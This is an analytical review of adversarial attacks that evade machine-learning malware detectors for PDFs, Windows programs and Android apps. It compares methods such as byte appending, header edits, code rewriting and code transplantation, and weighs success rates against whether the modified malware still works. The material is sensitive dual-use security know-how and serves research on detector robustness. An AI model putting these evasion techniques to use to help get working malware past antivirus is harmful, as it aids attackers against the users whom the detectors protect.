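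For the numerical version of PDFRate, the proxy worked slightly better than the real attack. The binary version provides little evidence because it resisted EvadeML without any hardening. This surprised Tong and colleagues, but part of the reason may be that binary features don't capture most of the changes made by inserting pages. In the example from Xu and colleagues, the added pages raised the number of objects from 11 to 230, which leaves a binary feature at 1. The evidence that the proxy works for content-based detectors therefore comes from a single version of one detector.

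Tong and colleagues concluded that the choice of features matters but did not establish why. One likely reason is that some features of a structure-based detector correspond directly to parts that the malware needs to work. The feature-space attack can delete /OpenAction/JS for a penalty of 0.005, although the same deletion would usually stop a real file from working. Hardening then trains the detector to resist this deletion, while the attack's search may never reach the long combinations of edits that EvadeML finds.

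This also shows a limit of deliberately training against too many changes, as Li and colleagues did for Android malware. Tong and colleagues' feature-space attack could change any feature, so it could produce every vector that EvadeML could, but the defense still failed.

### Conserved features

Tong and colleagues corrected the feature-space attack by preventing it from changing conserved features. These are binary features for which changing any one alone would destroy what the malware does. SL2013 has eight of them: /Pages, /OpenAction, /OpenAction/JS, /OpenAction/S, /Names and three paths below /Names that lead to scripts. Hidost has seven, and the binary version of PDFRate has four. The definition does not cover numerical features.

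They found the conserved features by experiment. A program deleted one object at a time from each malicious file in a set and ran the result in a sandbox. If the malicious behavior stopped, the program put an object from a harmless PDF in the deleted object's place and ran the file again. A path counted as conserved in that file only if both changes stopped the malicious behavior. To identify the conserved features for PDFRate, they deleted the objects at conserved paths and recorded which of PDFRate's features changed from 1 to 0.

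Some paths were conserved in some files but not in others. Tong and colleagues dropped a path if the files in which it was not conserved outnumbered those in which it was by at least three to one. If 40 files contain a path and it is conserved in 11 of them, it stays on the list, because the other 29 are fewer than three times 11, or 33. The rule can therefore prevent the proxy from making a change that a real attacker could make to most files. Xu and colleagues, for instance, had found working malware from which EvadeML had deleted /Names.

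Ordinary statistical methods do not find these features. When Tong and colleagues had a linear classifier select the eight most useful features of SL2013, only three were conserved, and it had to select 510 to include all eight conserved features. Such methods choose features that separate malicious from harmless files in the training data. A conserved feature, such as the presence of pages, may not separate them at all because harmless files have it too.

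For the same reason, conserved features make a poor detector on their own. A classifier that used only the eight resisted EvadeML completely, but when set to flag 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of ordinary malware. Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features in the detector and changed only the attack used for hardening, by adding the condition

x_i = x_M,i for every conserved feature i.

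With λ still at 0.005, this raised robust accuracy from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost. The feature-space attack had become weaker and the defense stronger, which supports the idea that the original attack had mostly made impossible changes.

The result depends on which features are fixed. Tong and colleagues also tried fixing only the conserved features that involve JavaScript, as an expert might do without running experiments. SL2013 then resisted every attack, better than with the full list fixed, but Hidost resisted only 53%, worse than with no features fixed. They did not determine how much small changes to the list matter.

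### Attacks the detectors had not seen

So far, hardening on the real attack looks like the safest choice wherever it is affordable. Tong and colleagues then tested the hardened detectors against other attacks, and those hardened on EvadeML often failed:

- Mimicry+, a stronger version of the 2014 attack on PDFRate, evaded the EvadeML-hardened numerical version with most files. The versions hardened in the feature space remained robust.
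- MalGAN uses a neural network to add features to malware. The robust accuracy of detectors hardened on EvadeML fell to 0% in most cases, while those hardened with conserved features fixed stayed at 100%.
- Reverse mimicry inserts a malicious script into a harmless PDF. It defeated most of the detectors hardened on EvadeML. It also evaded the others with some files, because it can place the script at a path for which SL2013 and Hidost have no feature.
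- A custom attack used a flaw in how the rebuilt PDFRate recognizes keywords to hide its conserved features. A classifier that used only those features detected nothing, and the EvadeML-hardened numerical version detected about 30%. Both versions hardened in the feature space detected everything, and the binary version hardened with conserved features fixed detected 98%.

The MalGAN result is the weakest evidence because nobody built the files. Tong and colleagues counted the attack as realizable because someone could add the corresponding objects, but a test that ignores the side effects of adding them may make the detectors that failed look less robust than they are. The other attacks used working files and support the same conclusion.

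Šrndić and Laskov saw a similar failure in 2014. When they added examples of an expected attack to PDFRate's training data, the detector resisted that attack but caught fewer than 10% of the files from a different one. EvadeML's variants also cover a narrow range, since they come from 40 malicious files and a few harmless PDFs that supply the inserted material. The feature-space attack does not have these limits and may expose the detector to more varied changes. Tong and colleagues did not show that this variety caused their result, and their comparison leaves open whether training on several real attacks at once would work as well. Later researchers compared realistic and unrealistic hardening in three domains.

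### False alarms

Feature-space hardening noticeably reduced the share of malware that Hidost and the numerical version of PDFRate detected when set to raise very few false alarms, a loss that robust accuracy does not measure. Holding the conserved features fixed recovered much of this loss for the binary detectors. Hardening on EvadeML caused almost no loss in these experiments. However, *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) notes that an earlier attempt at adversarial training on the same collection of files had raised the false-alarm rate to as much as 85%.

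Chen and colleagues limited the training attack by counting changes to the tree instead of changes to features. Inserting pages from another document can switch on up to 1,195 of their features, all in a single branch below the catalog, so an attacker who may change one branch can make a very large change in the feature space. The researchers reported a false-alarm rate of 0.56% for a detector hardened against such insertions and deletions.

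Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) re-tested both defenses in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* and found many more false alarms. They trained the detectors on the standard collection of PDFs and tested them on both that collection and a more varied one. Tong and colleagues' detector flagged 4.96% of harmless files in the standard collection and 12.59% in the more varied one. Chen and colleagues' detector flagged 1.89% and 25.28%, respectively.

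Against reverse mimicry, both older defenses had a robust accuracy of just over 50%. Liu and colleagues' own detector, which applies a language model to the objects and a neural network to the links between them, caught every attacked file. It flagged only 0.07% of harmless files in the standard collection and 4.77% in the more varied one. However, its language model had been trained on unlabelled files from both collections. When the researchers trained the language model on the standard collection alone, the detector flagged 8.6% of harmless files in the more varied collection, and its robust accuracy against reverse mimicry was 42%, below both older defenses.

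## What can be changed in a Windows program

The transformations available to an attacker, the first of Pierazzi and colleagues' four constraints, depend on the file format. In a Windows program, an attacker can write anything in the areas of the file that Windows never reads. Changing the code or the headers is harder, and Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018) warn in *Adversarial Malware Binaries* that a single mistake there can ruin the program.

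### What the loader reads

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format. Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial EXEmples*, describe its parts, which come in this order:

- The DOS header and stub are left over from older Microsoft systems. Modern Windows uses only the letters MZ and a four-byte number that gives the position of the PE header.
- The PE header and the "optional" header, which programs must have despite its name, hold the settings for loading the program.
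- The section table gives each section's name, its position in the file and its place in memory.
- The sections contain the code, data and constants.
- The overlay consists of any bytes after the last section.

The loader, the part of Windows that copies a program into memory, follows the positions given in the headers. It skips most of the DOS header, the overlay and the gaps between sections. The gaps exist because each section has to start at a multiple of a fixed number of bytes, such as 512. A section with 1,300 bytes of content then takes up 1,536 bytes in the file, and the compiler fills the other 236 with zeros.

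### What a byte-level network reads

MalConv, a neural network that Raff and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes no such distinction. It reads a file's raw bytes, up to a limit of about 2 MB, and learns its own features from them. Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, explain why this makes it vulnerable. MalConv turns each byte into a vector of eight numbers, called an embedding, and divides the file into windows of 500 bytes. It then applies 128 filters to every window and keeps only the strongest response of each filter:

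z_k = max r_k(w) over all windows w,

where r_k(w) is the response of filter k to window w. The last layers compute the malware score from these 128 values. At most 128 of about 4,200 windows therefore affect the score, and their positions don't matter. Bytes in the overlay can raise a value z_k as easily as the program's own code can. The attacker leaves the malicious code alone and adds material that the network associates with harmless programs, much as spammers add good words.

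Two other detectors appear in many of the same tests. A network by Coull and colleagues reads only the first 100 KB of a file and has five convolutional layers that keep some information about position. The EMBER model, named after a public collection of 1.1 million Windows files, uses decision trees and 2,381 expert-designed features. These features include the functions a program imports from Windows, properties of its headers and sections, and statistics about its bytes and text strings.

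The table lists the main changes that researchers have studied.

| Change | Room and cost | What stays intact | Detectors affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appended bytes | No practical limit, no other edits | Everything the loader reads | MalConv |
| Bytes in gaps | About 2,000 bytes on average | Everything the loader reads | MalConv, less often |
| Unused DOS header bytes | Up to about 290 bytes | Everything the loader reads | MalConv, and to some extent the 100 KB network |
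| New space in or after the headers | A few thousand bytes; positions in the headers need correcting | Code and data, but at new positions | Most byte-level networks |
| Injected sections | Megabytes; each needs an entry in the section table | The original sections | MalConv and the EMBER model |
| Rewritten code | Needs analysis of the machine code | Behavior, if the rewriting is correct | Byte-level networks and detectors that analyze the flow of the code |

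### Appended bytes and gaps

Kolosnjaji and colleagues attacked MalConv by appending up to 10,000 bytes to each of 200 malicious files. With bytes chosen by gradient, 60% of the files evaded the network. Random bytes had little effect.

The gradient leads to embedding vectors that belong to no byte, so the attack has to convert them back into bytes, which is a small inverse feature-mapping problem. In an example from Demetrio and colleagues, byte 0 has the vector (1, 2) and byte 1 has (1, 5). If the attack moves a vector from (1, 2) to (1, 4.5), it must choose the nearest byte, which is byte 1. This is easy with only 256 candidates, but an attack that converts its vectors only at the end can lose much of its effect. Demetrio and colleagues give this as one reason such an attack had little success in their tests.

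Kolosnjaji and colleagues had trained MalConv on half of a collection of 13,195 files. Suciu and colleagues trained it on 12.5 million files and compared this version with two others, one trained on EMBER and one on a few thousand files. They used a faster attack that calculates the gradient only once. With 10,000 appended bytes, it succeeded against 1% of files for the smallest training set, 33% for EMBER and 71% for the largest. An evaluator with only the small training set would have greatly overstated MalConv's robustness to this attack. Bytes copied from harmless programs showed the opposite pattern, with success rates of 9%, 2% and 1% in the same order. Suciu and colleagues attributed both results to overfitting in the model with the smallest training set.

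They also rebuilt Kolosnjaji and colleagues' attack, but none of the resulting files evaded detection. The one difference they knew of was that they filled short files up to the input size with a special symbol instead of zeros. They did not establish whether this caused the failure.

Gaps have less room than the end of the file, where bytes can be appended, but each byte changed in a gap has more effect. When Suciu and colleagues changed about 1,000 bytes in gaps, 27% of files evaded the largest model, compared with around 20% when they appended the same number of bytes. A changed byte in a gap shares its window with real content, so the attack does not have to build a convincing window from scratch. But the gaps soon run out, and the success rate never exceeded 28%.

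### Headers and injected sections

Appending bytes to a file doesn't affect a network that reads only the first 100 KB if the file is already longer than that. Demetrio and colleagues therefore made room near the start of the file, either by enlarging the DOS header or by moving the first section back, and updated the positions listed in the headers so that the loader could still find everything. These white-box attacks sharply lowered the detection rate of Coull and colleagues' network by adding bytes equal to about 2% of its input. Demetrio and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to depend on certain content being at certain positions.

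A white-box test overstated MalConv's robustness to the attack that moves a program's first section. The gradient at the new bytes was almost zero, so it gave the search little guidance. A black-box attack with a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradient, evaded MalConv with the same change. A white-box test therefore gives a worst case only if its search method can make use of full knowledge of the model.

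The EMBER model withstood all of these changes. The only attack that worked against it was GAMMA, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, which copies content from harmless programs. GAMMA failed against the 100 KB networks because they never read the added content. All these results come from only 104 malicious files.

### Files that stopped working

In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) trained a program to choose sequences of changes, such as adding imports or sections. It needed only the detector's verdict, malicious or benign. Against a decision-tree model, 12% of ransomware files evaded detection, which fell to 8% after the researchers retrained the model on evasive files. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) reports that such changes, chosen at random, evaded a model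 13% of the time, so the learned sequences may have added little.

*Bot Vs Bot Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection*, the slides from a 2017 Black Hat talk on the same project, reports that the changes lowered the average number of commercial antivirus engines that flagged a file from 35 to 25 out of 62. But the attack did not check whether the files still worked, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing this was difficult. One of their changes makes the program start in new code that then jumps to the original starting point. Demetrio and colleagues point out that if Windows loads the program at a different address, the jump can miss and crash the program. *AIMED-RL*, a later attack that also learns sequences of changes, starts from the premise that supposedly safe changes can corrupt files and that much of the earlier work had overestimated them. Any broken files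 counted as evasions make the detectors look less robust than they are.

*Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* argues for counting malware files that do not run as intended, since a security product should quarantine them too. That is a reasonable goal for a product, but a broken file does not do what the attacker wants.

Demetrio and colleagues avoid the problem by changing only what the format allows. They used a Windows 10 virtual machine to develop and check the changes but did not run every modified file. Their argument is strong for bytes that the loader ignores, but it doesn't cover programs that open their own file and read those bytes. Some malware, for example, keeps data it needs in the overlay.

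### Rewriting the code

A defender can remove appended bytes or blank out unused header bytes before classifying a file. Changes to the code itself are harder to remove because the program needs that code. *Malware Makeover* (Lucas, Sharif and colleagues, 2019) used tools that replace instructions with equivalent ones or move code around. Security researchers had built these tools to protect programs, since an exploit written for one version of the code may fail on another.

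Random rewriting was not enough to evade detection. In the white-box attack, Lucas and colleagues tried a random rewrite of each function and kept it only if it moved the embedding in the direction indicated by the gradient. Success rates were often close to 100% against three networks and reached 85% against some commercial products. The rewritten files were about as large and as fast as the originals.

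*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced MalGuise, which targets detectors that represent a program as a control-flow graph. The nodes of this graph are blocks of instructions, and the edges show which block can run after which. MalGuise changes both nodes and edges by moving a function call into a new block, adding instructions that have no net effect, and connecting the block to the rest of the program with jumps. Against the two graph-based detectors in the study, MalGraph and Magic, either half of the change alone succeeded less than 5% of the time, while the two together succeeded more than 97% of the time.

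Ling and colleagues also re-tested Lucas and colleagues' attack. They ran a random tenth of the evasive files in a sandbox and compared the system functions each file called with those its original called. The table gives the results in percent, with the detectors set to flag 1% of harmless files. The "working" columns give the share of evasive files that passed the sandbox test.

| Detector | Lucas and colleagues: evaded | Working | MalGuise: evaded | Working |
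|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalGraph | 15.6 | 41.8 | 97.5 | 91.8 |
| Magic | 12.8 | 39.6 | 99.3 | 93.5 |
| MalConv | 12.0 | 39.2 | 34.4 | 92.7 |

The older attack's rewriting tools were designed to preserve function, but only 41.8% of its evasive files still worked. If only working files count, its success rate against MalGraph falls from 15.6% to about 6.5%, and MalGuise's falls from 97.5% to about 89.5%. Ling and colleagues set the test's limit so that only about 0.5% of unmodified programs would fail when run twice, so the test's strictness does not explain the older attack's losses.

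MalGuise broke some files by disturbing an overlay that the malware needed, and others because they contained junk code that does not return from function calls in the usual way.

The older attack's low success rates are harder to explain. Ling and colleagues say they kept its published settings, and they suspect that general rewriting misses the features these detectors rely on. Success rates also depend heavily on the detection threshold, so rates measured at different thresholds are not comparable. When they set MalGraph to flag only 0.1% of harmless files, it needed stronger evidence to flag anything, and the older attack's success rate rose from 15.6% to 52.3%.

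MalGuise's success rate against MalConv rose from 34.4% to 97.8% when Ling and colleagues limited the added instructions to the 25 types that had worked most often. This version also evaded five antivirus products, with success rates between 13% and 75%.

A tool that removes dead code and simplifies the graph before classification lowered MalGuise's success rate only to 80% against MalGraph and 94% against Magic. A rule for detecting the relocated calls caught 97% of the modified files but also flagged 52% of harmless files.

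### Why bytes do not measure effort

The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much effort it takes the attacker or whether the program still works. Appending several megabytes leaves the program working and only makes it take up more disk space and longer to download. Rewriting code takes much more analysis, even if it changes far fewer bytes.

The number of bytes is also a poor guide to how well an attack works. In Suciu and colleagues' tests, the success rate of 10,000 appended bytes varied widely with MalConv's training data. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), a genetic algorithm with 10,000 bytes lowered MalConv's detection rate from 94.2% to 85.0%, a success rate of about 10%. The detection rate of a smoothed version with a robustness certificate fell by only one percentage point.

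As with the spam filters, a tight byte limit can make a model look more robust than it is. The one-step attack on Suciu and colleagues' largest model succeeded 13% of the time with 500 bytes and 71% of the time with 10,000. Nothing about Windows programs makes 500 bytes a more sensible limit than 10,000.

### EXE-Bench

Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, tested detectors over a wide range of budgets. They trained 30 models on the same data, about 600,000 files from EMBER, and attacked them with altered versions of 5,000 programs. They used three black-box attacks of increasing strength:

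- FullDOS replaces the unused bytes of the DOS header.
- Content-shift inserts up to 4,096 bytes before the first section.
- GAMMA injects between 5 and 50 sections with content from harmless programs, which can add megabytes.

Each attack used a genetic algorithm and could query the detector up to 500 times per program. The researchers also tested every altered file on the detectors it had not been designed for.

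They measured the size of a change by edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one file into the other. For each budget ε, the detection rate DR(ε) is the share of programs altered within that budget that the detector still catches. The robustness score is the area under this curve, divided by the largest budget so that it lies between 0 and 1:

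R = (1/ε_max) ∫ DR(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max.

A detector that catches 90% of programs over the first half of the range and 50% over the second half scores 0.70. The overall score is the average of R and three other measures: F1 score on ordinary files from the same period, F1 score on files from later years, and speed. The F1 score combines the share of malware detected with the share of flagged files that are malware. The table shows six of the 30 models.

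| Detector | Accuracy on ordinary files | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER model | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Coull and colleagues' network (first 100 KB) | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| The same network, smoothed by masking random bytes | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| NGramConv (short byte sequences) | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| ResNet18 (treats the file as an image) | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.61 |

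Accuracy on ordinary files is almost useless for predicting robustness here. MalConv matches the EMBER model's accuracy, but its robustness score is less than a quarter as high. ResNet18 fails even against the two weakest attacks, partly because cutting a file into rows of pixels puts unrelated bytes next to each other.

Ponte and colleagues conclude that Windows malware detectors still need features designed by experts. Demetrio and colleagues had earlier attributed the EMBER model's resistance to the fact that only a minority of its features depend on raw byte values. For example, injected sections change the file size and byte statistics but not the list of imported functions. An attacker can add imports, but removing those the malware uses would break it. In MalConv, by contrast, added bytes can compete directly with the original content for all 128 features.

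The second-place result of Coull and colleagues' network is less convincing. Ponte and colleagues note that much of the injected content may fall outside the 100 KB the network reads, so a bigger injection does not help the attacker. Yet Demetrio and colleagues' white-box attacks had evaded networks of this design with a few thousand bytes near the start of the file. The network's score of 0.79 against black-box attacks with 500 queries therefore probably overstates how well it would resist an attacker who knew its design.

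The score also has the same weakness as counting bytes. If the range ran to 4 MB, budgets of up to 4,096 bytes would make up only 0.1% of it, and the area would depend almost entirely on the results of large injections. Two detectors could have nearly the same score even if one failed at 100 bytes and the other at 4,000.

The benchmark includes no attacks that rewrite code, in part because they need expensive commercial software. It also has no detectors based on control-flow graphs, so its ranking can't be used to judge how well a detector would resist MalGuise. Adversarially trained models were left out because they would have taken too long to train. Ponte and colleagues attacked the smoothed models only with files designed for other detectors, because direct attacks needed too much computing power. This should have favored the smoothed models, but the smoothed versions of Coull and colleagues'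 network still scored lower on robustness than the original.

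## Whether a modified Android app still works

On Android, as on Windows, many modified programs that evade a detector no longer work. The functional rate is the share of evading programs that still behave as the originals did.

The functional rate is hard to measure because program equivalence is undecidable in general. For example, if someone inserts a long calculation at the start of an app, the modified app can behave like the original only if the calculation ends, and no algorithm can decide this for every calculation.

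To show that a modified app still works, researchers either argue that the changes cannot affect its behavior, for example because the added code never runs, or test the app. The argument covers everything the app might do, but it fails if the tool that makes the changes has a bug. Tests can reveal such bugs, but only in the parts of the app that run during the test.

### From repackaging to traces

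An Android app comes as an APK, a compressed archive. Its main parts are a manifest, which states what the app needs to run, such as permissions, and files that hold the compiled code, screen layouts and resources such as pictures (Berger, Dvir and colleagues, 2022, *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*). To modify an app, an attacker unpacks the archive, edits the contents, repacks them and signs the result, because Android installs only signed apps.

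In June 2026, Scano and colleagues reviewed how researchers had tested ten earlier attacks. The tests form a ladder:

| Test | What a passing app does | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repackaging | Goes back together into a signed archive | Android may refuse to install it |
| Installation | Installs on a phone or emulator | It may crash when it starts |
| Launch | Starts and keeps running | The malicious part may have stopped working |
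| Logs | Runs without fatal errors in Android's log, or writes expected messages | The malicious part may fail without an error |
| API-call traces | Calls the same Android functions as the original | The calls may have different inputs or results |

The researchers did not run a trace test for any of the ten attacks, and for two of them they checked only whether the app could be repackaged. *DMLDroid* (2025) used a check that ranks between these two. Its attack changes an app's permissions and its intents, which are messages that request an action from another part of the phone's software. The researchers ran each modified app on an emulator with Monkey, a program that taps the screen at random, and compared the app's behavior log with the original's.

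Random tapping reaches only part of an app's code, and two runs may reach different parts. Malware often works in the background, so the screen and the log may not show whether it is active. Some malware also detects emulators and does nothing on them, so a working original and a broken copy can look the same.

Scano and colleagues ran the original and modified versions of each app on a real phone, using a program that explores an app's screens in a fixed order so that both versions receive similar input. During the four-minute test, they recorded calls to security-relevant Android functions, such as those for networking and data storage. A modified app fails if it has a fatal error, if injected code runs, or if it never calls a function that the original called.

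This test can also fail an app that works, because two runs of the same app may differ, for instance when a server does not respond. For Windows programs, Ling and colleagues set their limit so that only about 0.5% of unmodified programs would fail. Scano and colleagues report no such figure, so some of the failures they found may be due to chance.

### Drebin and Sec-SVM

These attacks usually target Drebin, which Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues introduced in 2014. Drebin examines an app without running it, and each of its binary features records whether the app contains a particular component, such as a permission or a web address.

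Drebin's classifier is a linear SVM, which adds up weighted features and flags the app if the score is above 0. Training chooses weights that separate malicious from harmless apps by a wide margin, but it tends to give a few features very large weights, which helps an attacker. If an app scores 2.1 and two harmless features have weights of −1.5 and −0.8, adding both lowers the score to −0.2 and the app evades detection.

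Sec-SVM, which Demontis, Melis and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps every weight between −k and k. Changing one feature then moves the score by at most k, so an attacker has to change more than s/k features to bring a score of s below 0. With k = 0.2, the app that scores 2.1 needs at least 11 changes instead of two.

Limiting the weights makes Sec-SVM miss more unmodified malware. Pierazzi and colleagues tested both detectors on 5,952 unmodified malicious apps. Drebin caught 5,330 (90%), and Sec-SVM caught 4,108 (69%). They attribute part of the difference to the defense itself and part to minor problems in training their version of Sec-SVM.

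### Transplanting code from harmless apps

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked both detectors by transplanting code from harmless apps into malware. They took the 500 features that most strongly indicated a harmless app and collected up to five code fragments for each. A fragment contains the code that refers to the feature, all the functions it calls, and the statements that prepare its inputs. Using full knowledge of the detector, they then added the fragments that lowered its score most, until it classified the app as harmless.

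The researchers argue that the malware still works because the attack only adds code, and puts each added fragment behind a condition that is always false, so the fragment never runs. The condition is a logical formula with no solution, which makes it hard for analysis software to recognise the fragment as dead code. They also left out declarations that would make Android offer the malware as, say, a PDF reader, because a user who chose it would start the transplanted code. Finally, they installed and started the modified apps on an emulator. They called this a smoke test, meaning that it shows only that the app is not fundamentally damaged.

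The experiment used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malicious. The attack succeeded against both detectors on every app that the researchers managed to build, but this 100% success rate excludes the apps on which the transplantation software failed. The table shows the share of apps that the software could build when the attack stopped just past the decision boundary and when it continued until it had a safety margin.

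| Detector | Just past the boundary | With a safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 89.5% | 85.0% |
| Sec-SVM | 80.4% | 73.3% |

Pierazzi and colleagues excluded the failures because they came from bugs in a research prototype, which better software could avoid. Excluding them is reasonable for judging whether evasive versions of these apps could exist. But an attacker with this software would have had no app to use in those cases, so the figures in the table are better estimates of what the attack achieved.

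Even the lowest of these figures counts against Sec-SVM. The apps that evaded it were similar in size and complexity to those that evaded the other detector, and adding the code usually took less than 100 seconds. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore concluded that counting changed features had overstated Sec-SVM's robustness. The clearest effect of the extra changes was on builds, which failed 9 to 12 percentage points more often for Sec-SVM.

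### Re-testing the transplanted apps

When Scano and colleagues ran the original code on 100 malicious apps, it built only four that evaded Drebin and none that evaded Sec-SVM. All four installed, but none ran.

The researchers found two faults. First, the software that inserts the fragments did not recognise the always-false condition as a place where it could insert code. A small change to the condition fixed this, and all 100 apps then built and installed. The second fault appeared when they tried to run 50 of the apps and none got past startup. A test that ended with installation would have missed it.

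The remaining fault was in the fragments' dependencies. The software had added unnecessary copies of Android's own classes, with a setting that Android does not allow, so the phone rejected them. After the researchers removed these classes, all 50 apps ran without fatal errors.

The trace test still found differences in many of the 50 apps. The paper's table lists 32 as passing, but its text gives 38. The functional rate is therefore 64% or 76%, and with so few apps, each figure has a margin of error of 12 or 13 percentage points.

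Scano and colleagues attribute the failures to the added conditions. The transplanted fragments never run, but the conditions in front of them do, and running them can change what the app does next. This explanation is plausible, though they do not trace individual failures to particular conditions. If it is right, the argument from construction was incomplete even without the bugs.

It is not fully clear why Pierazzi and colleagues could build most of their apps when almost none could be built in the re-test, but differences in software versions are a likely reason. Scano and colleagues found that the attack depended heavily on the versions of several Android tools, and they settled on a configuration only after contacting the original researchers and trying several. The emulator used in 2020 may also have accepted classes that the Android 11 phone rejected.

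The conclusion about Sec-SVM still holds after the re-test. With the code repaired, every modified app evaded both detectors, and most of them would still work whichever functional rate applies.

### Two more attacks and a rival

Scano and colleagues also tested 50 modified apps that Li and Li had released with *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*. Twenty ran without crashing, and eight passed the trace test. Li and Li had themselves found that three of eight apps ran, a similar share. Some of the apps crashed because the attack had stored text in places that cannot hold it, or had renamed a class in one place but not another.

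AdvDroidZero, which He, Xia and colleagues published in 2023, also transplants code, but it needs no knowledge of the detector's features or parameters. It modifies the app, submits it to the detector and uses the response to choose the next change. The table compares the attacks, including Scano and colleagues' own, DroidBreaker.

| Attack | Built and installed | Ran without fatal errors | Passed the trace test |
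|---|---|---|---|
| Transplantation, original code (Drebin) | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Transplantation, condition repaired | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Transplantation, both faults repaired | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 (38 in the text) |
| Li and Li, released apps | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

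With up to 40 submissions per app, AdvDroidZero evaded Drebin 84% of the time and Sec-SVM 89% of the time. Scano and colleagues estimate that these rates fall to 48% and 51% if only working apps count. They multiplied each success rate by the average share of apps that still worked, without checking which of the evasive apps worked.

The estimate may still be too high. Only 66 of 100 apps passed the installation test, yet 42 of 50 ran without fatal errors. That would be very unlikely if the 50 were a random half of the 100, so they probably came from the apps that had installed. If the 84% includes apps that could not be installed, the share that both evaded Drebin and worked would be closer to 31%.

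The auditors, Scano and colleagues, are promoting a competing attack, DroidBreaker, so their treatment of its failures deserves scrutiny. DroidBreaker has a functional rate of 92%, which lowers its success against Drebin from 94% to 86%. Scano and colleagues attribute all four failures to causes outside the attack. Two apps broke even when the researchers unpacked and repacked them unchanged, and for the other two the recording software could not reconstruct the calls. They still counted all four as failures, which is fair because the same problems could affect any of the attacks.

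DroidBreaker's advantage is too large for such problems to explain, but its small, tested edits are a good explanation. Before the attack starts, DroidBreaker applies the candidate edits together and rebuilds the app. If the build fails, it splits the edits into smaller groups to find the ones responsible, then discards them. The white-box version changed an average of 8.6 components per app, compared with 913.5 for transplantation.

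Small edits may be easier for a defender to remove. DroidBreaker adds permissions that the app never uses and disabled modules with no code behind them. Pierazzi and colleagues criticised an earlier attack for additions of this kind, because software could detect and delete them before classification. Scano and colleagues reply that no machine-learning malware detector does this, and that finding unreachable code is difficult and prone to error. Unreachable code is hard to find, but a module with no code behind it should be easier to spot.

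On VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products, DroidBreaker's changes reduced the average share of products that flagged an app from 27% to 13%. As a simple control, signing the original app with a new certificate lowered the share to 22%, so over a third of the reduction did not require the attack's edits.

### REPLICANT's search over transplanted code

An attack can succeed because the attacker has useful changes available or because the attacker chooses well among them. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, August 2026) separates these two factors, calling the available changes the capability set and the method of choosing among them the strategy. It compares strategies using the same set of transplantable fragments, 3,143 of which affect Drebin's features. The exception is AdvDroidZero's strategy, which was given a smaller set of 662 changes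 because it performed worse with the full set.

REPLICANT learns its strategy by trial and error on a surrogate, a detector that the attacker trains on separate data. At each step it either adds a fragment to the app or submits the app to the detector, which returns only a label. It gains 100 points for an evasion and loses one point for each added fragment and each detected submission, so it learns to use few of either. The attacker can then use the learned strategy against another detector without knowing its features or design.

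The researchers tested this with seven kinds of detector and three sets of features. They tried 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target and allowed 20 submissions per app. The table gives the average success rates in percent. In the "matched" column, the surrogate and target have the same design, features and training period but different training data.

| Strategy | Matched | All combinations |
|---|---|---|
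| REPLICANT | 96.6 | 78.8 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues | 77.7 | 65.2 |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| Random choice | 62.6 | 59.4 |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7 | 56.6 |

Choosing at random succeeded 59.4% of the time and the learned strategy added 19.4 percentage points, so most of REPLICANT's success comes from the fragments. The strategies of AdvDroidZero and of EvadeDroid, another transplantation attack, did about as well as random choice. However, both normally use the target's confidence scores, and here they had to use the surrogate's instead. The comparison therefore shows how they perform when a detector returns only labels, and may not be a good guide to how they perform with the target's scores.

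REPLICANT's ability to react to the target also matters. When McFadden and colleagues made apps that evaded the surrogate and submitted them unchanged to the target, only 43.3% evaded detection.

These percentages depend on how the researchers define malware. In the main experiments, an app counted as malicious if at least two VirusTotal products flagged it. Raising the threshold to four increased the success rate of REPLICANT to 94.1% and of random choice to 81.8%. McFadden and colleagues explain that the stricter labels made detection easier to learn, which gave the attacker better surrogates. Success rates from studies with different thresholds are therefore not comparable.

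A larger uncertainty is whether the modified apps would work. McFadden and colleagues calculated each fragment's effect on the features in advance and ran the attacks on feature vectors. They do not report building or running any of the modified apps. Their argument that the attacks are realizable again rests on how the attacks are constructed, using fragments from real apps and only adding code. They also excluded fragments whose classes conflict with those already added, and fragments that bring in more than three permissions or 60 classes.

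The re-test of the 2020 attack gives reason to doubt this argument, because that attack used the same kind of transplanted code. If REPLICANT's apps worked only as often as those from the repaired transplantation attack, its average success rate would fall from 78.8% to about 50%, or to 60% with the higher of the two reported rates. The true rate could be even lower for apps that need many fragments, since builds in 2020 failed more often when the attack needed more changes.

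The feature vectors may also be inaccurate. In the re-test, estimates made beforehand left out at least half of the features that transplantation changed. The extra features did not stop the attack from evading Drebin or Sec-SVM, but nobody has checked how they would affect the other detectors in this comparison.

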